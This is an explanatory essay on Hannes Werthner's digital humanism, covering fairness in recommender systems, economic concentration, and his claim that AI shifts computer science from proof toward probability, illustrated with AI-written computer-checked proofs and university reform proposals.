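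A better answer is to separate a general duty to help from liability for a particular harm, though Werthner doesn't develop this distinction. Suppose a booking site secretly ranks hotels by the commission they pay. The programmer who writes the code can object, a researcher can expose the practice and a regulator can forbid it. All three share some responsibility for what happens, but the executive made the decision and the company took the money, so they should bear the penalty. The manifesto provides part of this answer by demanding that decision makers be accountable, but it doesn't explain how to identify them when hundreds of people at a company worked on the ranking.

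### What happens when values conflict?

Neidhardt, Werthner and Woltran write that computer scientists like to solve problems but do not always see the long-term effects of their solutions. They point to the industrial revolution, in which engineers built the steam engine, but workers, unions and intellectuals from many backgrounds brought about social welfare. They also write that research is badly organised for cooperation between disciplines. The disciplines use the same words differently, and reviewers often turn down young researchers who work between two fields because they are not specialised enough in either.

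Werthner and Knees revised a roadmap from a 2022 workshop. The roadmap relates sixteen research topics to seven problem areas, including surveillance and the environment. One of the topics is fairness, and Werthner asks whether a recommender system should be fair to providers, to users or to a particular group of them.

For example, two hotels may suit a group of travellers almost equally well, with scores of 0.75 and 0.74. Ranking by score always puts the first hotel on top, so it may get most of the bookings because of a difference no guest would notice. Alternating the two treats the hotels equally, but half the travellers see a slightly worse suggestion first. Most people would probably accept that, though many would not if the scores were 0.75 and 0.50. An economist can estimate the losses under each rule and a sociologist can find out whom it hurts, but neither discipline can determine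 how much accuracy is worth giving up for fairness.

Critics can therefore object that the manifesto's principles are too general to settle the cases where people need them. Werthner and his co-authors largely agree, and reply that such questions "need political answers". The principles then set an agenda for voters and parliaments. Werthner's definition of digital humanism limits what a majority can decide, because it includes full respect for universal human rights. Without that limit, the principles would be empty. It rules out some answers, such as mass surveillance by popular vote, but does not settle the hotel ranking.

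The joint essay also weakens the manifesto's strictest rule, that humans must make every decision that could affect human rights. It cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Paul Meehl for the finding that simple statistical formulas often beat human experts, particularly in long-term decisions. It concludes that the real issue is "how and when to combine humans and machines". This concession is sensible, but Werthner restated the rule in 2024 without any such qualification, and he has not said which decisions he would now let a formula make.

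Critics of humanism say that it places humans above nature and that its educational ideal has supported beliefs in European superiority. Werthner's position on nature has developed. The manifesto mentions ecology only in passing, while his 2024 chapter lists the environmental burden of computing among the critical issues and calls for technology that serves "the human, the society, and nature". He still argues mostly for a sustainable society, which will not satisfy critics who value nature for its own sake.

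On Europe, Werthner and his co-editors reply in the preface to *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* that the movement has no colonial mission, and they cite its stance on digital sovereignty as evidence. Werthner's chapter on digital sovereignty is poor evidence for this, because it is about how Europe can hold its own against the United States and China. The same volume contains better evidence, a chapter on decolonising technology by Anna Bon and seven co-authors, several of them from the Global South.

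### Does he take economic power seriously enough?

"Technology is a political issue and a social issue," Werthner said at a discussion reported in CAIML's *Panel Discussion*. One of his two arguments for this is that companies prefer to regulate themselves, and their ethics work may be only for show. The joint essay cites Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its research on the ethics of AI.

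The other argument is more interesting because it doesn't require anyone to behave badly. The three authors write that the outcome could be poor even if everybody acted ethically, since an evolutionary process may get stuck at a point that is better than its surroundings but far from the best. In online travel, for example, hotels reasonably list their rooms on the biggest site because the guests are there, and guests reasonably search it because the hotels are there. The result is a near-monopoly that no single hotel or guest can undo, and an ethics course for programmers would not change it.

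Werthner treats users' data as unpaid work, and he blames rising inequality on growing concentration and a "neoliberal ideology" of deregulation. He and his co-editors wrote in the 2024 textbook that market forces "will not deliver the required remedies". The objection that digital humanism examines economic power too little, associated with the Marxist media theorist Christian Fuchs, is therefore unfair as a description of Werthner's diagnosis.

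The evidence for Werthner's economic history is weaker than his language suggests. Inequality has risen in most rich countries since the 1980s, when personal computers spread, but much else changed in those years, and he admits that the causes are hard to isolate. He also reports that productivity growth has halved since then, which is somewhat at odds with his emphasis on automation, because automation should raise output per worker.

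The objection is stronger against his remedies. The joint essay names three options: building European infrastructure, regulating the companies or nationalising them. It raises hard questions about each and endorses none. In 2024 Werthner summarised the manifesto as demanding that regulators "break up" technology monopolies, although the original only calls on them to "intervene". Lee warns that breaking up monopolies could make matters worse by speeding up the production of new variants.

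In his sovereignty chapter, Werthner prefers "strategic autonomy" to sovereignty. He argues that Europe should choose the sectors that matter most to it and welcome foreign companies there as long as they follow its rules. This addresses who makes the rules, but not ownership or the advertising model. A European platform that made its money from clicks would have the same reasons to provoke its users as an American one. Werthner points to other models, including Wikipedia and Taiwan's g0v community, which builds tools for citizens to take part in government, but he doesn't explain how they could displace a company that holds most of a market.

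Werthner and his co-authors expected long global political discussions, "often devastatingly ineffective". They compared these with the debate about a Tobin tax, a levy on financial transactions that gained support after the 2008 crisis but, they noted, had still come to nothing thirteen years later.

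## Werthner on computer science after generative AI

Until 2024 Werthner wrote mostly about what computing does to society. Since then he has also argued that AI is changing computer science itself. A workshop at the Institute for Human Sciences (IWM) in Vienna discussed this idea on 28 and 29 November 2024. Its unsigned programme, *A Paradigm Shift in Computer Science?*, describes a possible move "from logic and algorithmic certainty to probability and LLMs as story machines". LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots and write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Werthner moderated the first of the workshop's eight panels.

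A year later he made the claim in his own name and without the word "possible". On 21 November 2025 he gave a keynote called "The Role of Computer Science in the Age of AI" at a research conference on digital humanism. According to his abstract in DIGHUM-RES25's *Program for Friday, November 21st* (2025), computer science used to concentrate on solving problems in practice and on "correctness, certainty and provability" in theory. Uncertain statements based on probability are now replacing this, he wrote. He called this a challenge from "inside" the discipline and described another from "outside", AI's effects on society, which computer scientists cannot study with their own methods alone. His web page, TU Wien's *Digital Humanism Initiative*, lists a January 2026 preprint with the keynote's title.

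He attributes this to sub-symbolic AI, which learns statistical patterns from data rather than following explicit logical rules. Language models are one example.

### Sorting a list in two ways

Sorting a list of numbers is a simple example of the challenge from inside. A classic method, insertion sort, takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those it has already sorted. Given 7, 2, 9, 4, it produces [7], then [2, 7], [2, 7, 9] and finally [2, 4, 7, 9].

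A short proof shows that this works for every finite list, including lists that nobody will ever sort. After each step, the numbers handled so far are in order and none is missing. This is trivially true of the first number, and putting the next number in its place keeps it true, so it still holds at the end of the list.

A language model that answers directly writes the sorted list one piece at a time, choosing each piece by the probabilities it has learned. It will almost certainly sort four numbers correctly, but nobody can derive this from its billions of weights, so people have to test it. If tests show that it places each number correctly 99.9% of the time, and if its errors are independent, it would sort a list of ten numbers perfectly 99% of the time, but a list of a thousand only about 37% of the time (0.999 to the power of 1,000). These figures would hold only for lists like the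 ones tested.

A program can rely on probability and still be dependable, though. Programmers have long used a randomised test for prime numbers in which a number that isn't prime passes a single round at most a quarter of the time. After twenty independent rounds, the chance of a wrong answer is below one in a trillion. Mathematicians have proved that limit, but nobody has proved anything like it for a language model's answers to ordinary questions. The contrast Werthner wants to make is therefore better drawn between errors with a proven limit and errors that people can only measure.

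How people use the model also matters. When asked to sort a long list, a current model can write and run a sorting program. If that program is a correct insertion sort, the old proof applies again.

### Was there an old paradigm?

Thomas Haigh, a historian at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, raised the first objection as the speaker on Werthner's panel in 2024. In *The History of AI*, he showed a slide that read "New paradigm! What was the old one?" He pointed out that historians of science have been wary of "paradigm shifts" since the 1980s. He sees computer science as an unusually federated discipline, which drew its first staff from electronic engineering, numerical analysis and several other fields.

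His evidence partly supports Werthner. Theory did have enormous prestige. Between 1975 and 1994, nine theorists and nobody from AI won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. But AI was hardly a science of certainty then either. It relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often work, and Allen Newell, one of its founders, thought this choice had set AI apart from the rest of computer science.

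Haigh also says the turn to probability began long before chatbots. In the 1990s AI researchers took up Judea Pearl's probabilistic methods, and others trained statistical models on large collections of text, without neural networks. Werthner's own field fits this history, since a travel site that recommends a hotel because similar guests liked it is predicting, without proof, that the next guest will like it too.

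The biggest change is how widely people use such systems. Haigh contrasts the symbolic AI of the 20th century, which rarely left the laboratory, with today's neural networks, which run on the big technology platforms. A method that was once one specialty among many now affects nearly everyone in the discipline, though "replaced" is too strong a word for the history.

### Proofs written by AI

The mathematics of 2026 is a harder test for Werthner's claim. In September the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. On 26 October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.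 *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by the company's staff needed 24 days. The work also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

In such work the agents write every step in a formal language. A proof checker, which is an ordinary deterministic program, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the checker rejects a step, the agents try something else. Failed attempts take time and money but don't make the finished proof less certain, because readers have to trust the checker rather than the agents. Someone also has to make sure that the formal statement really is Fermat's theorem and not an easier one that looks like it.

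So a probabilistic system proposes an answer, and a deterministic one decides whether to accept it. Proof makes it possible to get reliable results from an unreliable source here, so probability hasn't replaced it. The errors in the published arguments suggest that the new kind of proof is more certain than the old one.

Werthner spoke before either result, so he can't be blamed for leaving them out, but one of his own examples already supported the same conclusion. He mentioned that AI was tackling the SAT problem, with better results than those of the people who had won the competitions. The SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable makes a logical formula true. Finding such a choice can be extremely hard, but a program can easily check one by putting the values in. If no choice works, a solver can supply a proof for another program to check. An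 AI's success at SAT is therefore poor evidence that provability is disappearing.

The idea of combining the two kinds of system was also familiar in Vienna. The 2024 workshop had a panel on it, and Werthner had earlier proposed a recommender with a statistical part and a logical part.

### Where no program can check the answer

Werthner's claim is much stronger outside mathematics, as in automatic translation, another of his examples. No program can prove that a German sentence has the tone of the English original, because nobody can state formally what "the same tone" means. The same goes for a summary of a patient's history or a suggestion for a quiet hotel. People can compare the output with what experts would have written, but this again gives only measured error rates.

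Many tasks lie in between. At the conference where Werthner spoke, researchers presented a system for planning power lines. One part searches for promising routes, and a second, based on logic, checks whether they respect the constraints of the people affected. According to the abstract in DIGHUM-RES25, the system consistently found feasible routes that intruded less on private land. The work is divided as it is in the proofs, but the big difference is that this checker can apply only the constraints that somebody has written down. It can't take account of a village's attachment to a particular hill, for example, until someone asks about it and turns the answer into a rule.

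A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but few programs have a complete specification, and the specification may be wrong. As AI makes code and proofs easier to produce, more of the work is finding out what people want and stating it precisely.

Carsten Binnig, the dean of computer science at TU Darmstadt, draws an optimistic conclusion from this. In *Why AI Does Not Eat Computer Science* (TU Darmstadt, 2026), he argues that computer science has always made programming more productive by raising the level of abstraction, from machine code to modern languages, and that AI is the next step. Somebody still has to judge whether the code is correct, efficient and secure. He expects programmers to combine natural language with formal methods, because everyday language is too ambiguous for complex systems.

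The comparison with earlier steps is weak in one respect. A compiler translates a programming language into machine code by fixed rules, and its makers can prove it correct, but a model that turns an English request into code has no such rules to define what is correct. Binnig concedes part of this when he writes that classical testing assumes fixed behaviour, while AI-driven systems may change over time. This problem is close to Werthner's challenge from inside. Universities also can't infer from the need for expertise how many experts to train, since one researcher was enough to direct the work on Fermat's theorem.

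### The pressure from outside

Werthner's second claim is that AI raises social questions too large for computer scientists to leave to others. His abstract mentions energy use, economic concentration and humanity's role. He says computer science must work with the social sciences and humanities, or adopt some of their methods, "almost as if it were becoming a social science itself".

Cooperating with other disciplines is quite different from taking over their methods, as a study presented on the morning of the keynote shows. Annabel Resch and her colleagues examined a model that an Austrian insurer uses to predict which claims will become unusually expensive. Using 450,000 claims, they found significant discrimination against women. They could reduce it, but the predictions got worse. They needed statistics and a definition of discrimination to measure it, and they could consult a lawyer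 about the definition. To find out how the discrimination arose, someone might have to read case files and interview claims staff. A computer scientist can ask a sociologist to do that or spend years learning to do it properly.

The first option is easier to defend. Physicists had to talk to diplomats after 1945, but physics did not become a branch of political science. Werthner's "almost" allows for this option, and so does the definition of informatics he takes from Nygaard, which has included information processes in society since the 1980s. On that definition, the outside pressure makes computer scientists attend to a part of their subject that most of them have neglected, without changing what the discipline is about.

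Hans Akkermans, who co-wrote the Vienna Manifesto with Werthner, goes further. In *Decolonizing the Future*, a talk in the initiative's lecture series, Akkermans (2025) said that computer science had gone from a technical discipline to a "technosocial" one and that its self-image had not kept up. He spoke of "a kind of Oppenheimer moment", in which the field has lost its innocence.

### Research moves to companies

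The programme of the 2024 workshop also raises the concern that research is shifting from universities to large IT platforms because of the resources it requires. Werthner had made the same point in his 2024 chapter, writing that academic institutions are less and less able to keep up. The two proofs of 2026 are consistent with this, since both came from companies. According to TU Wien Informatics (2026), Werthner's own university, TU Wien, announced a temporary hiring freeze on 29 June 2026 for posts paid from its general budget, because its funding for 2028 to 2030 was uncertain.

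Universities never had full control over this research, however. Haigh notes that the US defence department's research agency was the biggest funder of computing projects in the 1960s. But the agency paid universities to do the work, so the people and machines stayed there, whereas investors now pay companies, which can decide what to publish.

The shift is also uneven, since almost no university can train the largest models, while the logical side of the field is still within reach. In August 2026 TU Wien Informatics reported that Vampire, an automatic proof-search program that TU Wien researchers help develop, had won every division of the international competition for such systems. A small academic group could also direct a team of AI agents, as Anthropic's researcher did, if it could pay for them. But it would then depend on a company for its main tool, and the company could change the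 price or withdraw the model. This would be awkward for a group that wants to study the company's own models.

### What he and the workshops propose

From 8 to 13 March 2026, 22 people attended a workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, and one more took part remotely. Carlo Ghezzi, Lynda Hardman, Edward Lee and Julia Neidhardt organised it. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's schedule, Werthner gave an invited presentation in the session on digital humanism. Lee and Yannis Ioannidis had the session on the paradigm shift, which also included a demonstration of "vibe coding", in which people describe a program in plain words and AI writes it.

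The organisers' plan, in Schloss Dagstuhl's *The Role of Computer Science in the New World* (2026), names five areas for reform:

- **Research** should look at how the paradigm shift affects established methods, and become more transparent and accountable.
- **Teaching** should include ethical, social and philosophical perspectives.
- **Collaboration** with the humanities, social sciences and law should become closer.
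- **Engagement** with society and industry should steer technology towards democratic values and public well-being.
- **Universities** should reorganise themselves so that disciplines can work together more easily.

These are general aims more than concrete proposals. Hardly anyone at a university would object to them, and they leave open who should give up money, posts or teaching hours. Most of the participants were computer scientists, and nine of the 23 had co-written the Vienna Manifesto, so the group was not well placed to find out what sociologists or lawyers would want from such a partnership.

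Akkermans is more specific about teaching. He wants new curricula and thinks adding an ethics course is not enough, because ethics teaching in the West usually concerns how individuals behave, while the problems are systemic. He points to EURIDICE, an EU-funded project with a €9.7 million budget that is setting up an interdisciplinary master's degree on digital society. The University of Graz has tried a smaller "micro-degree" on AI and society, which is also open to people already in work. It is worth 16 credits, about a quarter of a year's full-time study, and combines a compulsory technical course with electives in ethics, law, economics and education.

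The hard part of planning a computer science degree is deciding what to leave out. If AI writes more of the code, departments could cut some of the hours now spent on programming exercises. But the challenge from inside requires more logic and statistics, so that graduates can write specifications and measure errors, and the challenge from outside requires more law and sociology. These subjects compete for the same hours. A department that cut theory to make room for social science would weaken the knowledge of logic that proof checkers depend on.

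The most concrete idea about university structure connected with Werthner is the title of his interview with Sophie Wiesinger, *TU Wien Should Have a Philosophy Department*. A department has its own posts and can promote people whose work a computer science committee might not value. That would help with the problem of young researchers falling between two fields, which he and his co-authors described in 2022.

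Werthner ended the abstract of his keynote by asking whether digital humanism provides a framework for all this. Four months later, the Dagstuhl organisers took it as their framework from the start. Digital humanism suits the outside challenge, for which it at least supplies aims, such as human rights and democratic control. It offers much less on the inside challenge. The manifesto's principles don't help anyone put a limit on a language model's errors, which is work for logicians and statisticians.

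The Dagstuhl group planned to produce its own manifesto and a roadmap for research and education. In October 2026 Schloss Dagstuhl still presented both as plans, and there is no sign that the manifesto has appeared since. This is not unusually slow, since the centre took until November 2025 to publish the manifesto of a March 2025 workshop on computing and climate change, in *Dagstuhl Manifestos, Volume 11, Issue 1* (2025).

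Werthner was due to take up the same questions on 6 October 2026 as moderator of an online panel with Gaétan Hains, Paola Inverardi and Alexander Wolf. According to TU Wien's announcement, *The Future of Computer Science in Academia* (2026), the panel would discuss what to teach, how to do research and on which topics, and what role computer science should have in the university. On 24 October the faculty's news list still showed only the invitation, so whether the panel took place is unconfirmed. Many past events also appear there only as invitations, so the lack of a report does not suggest that TU Wien cancelled the panel.
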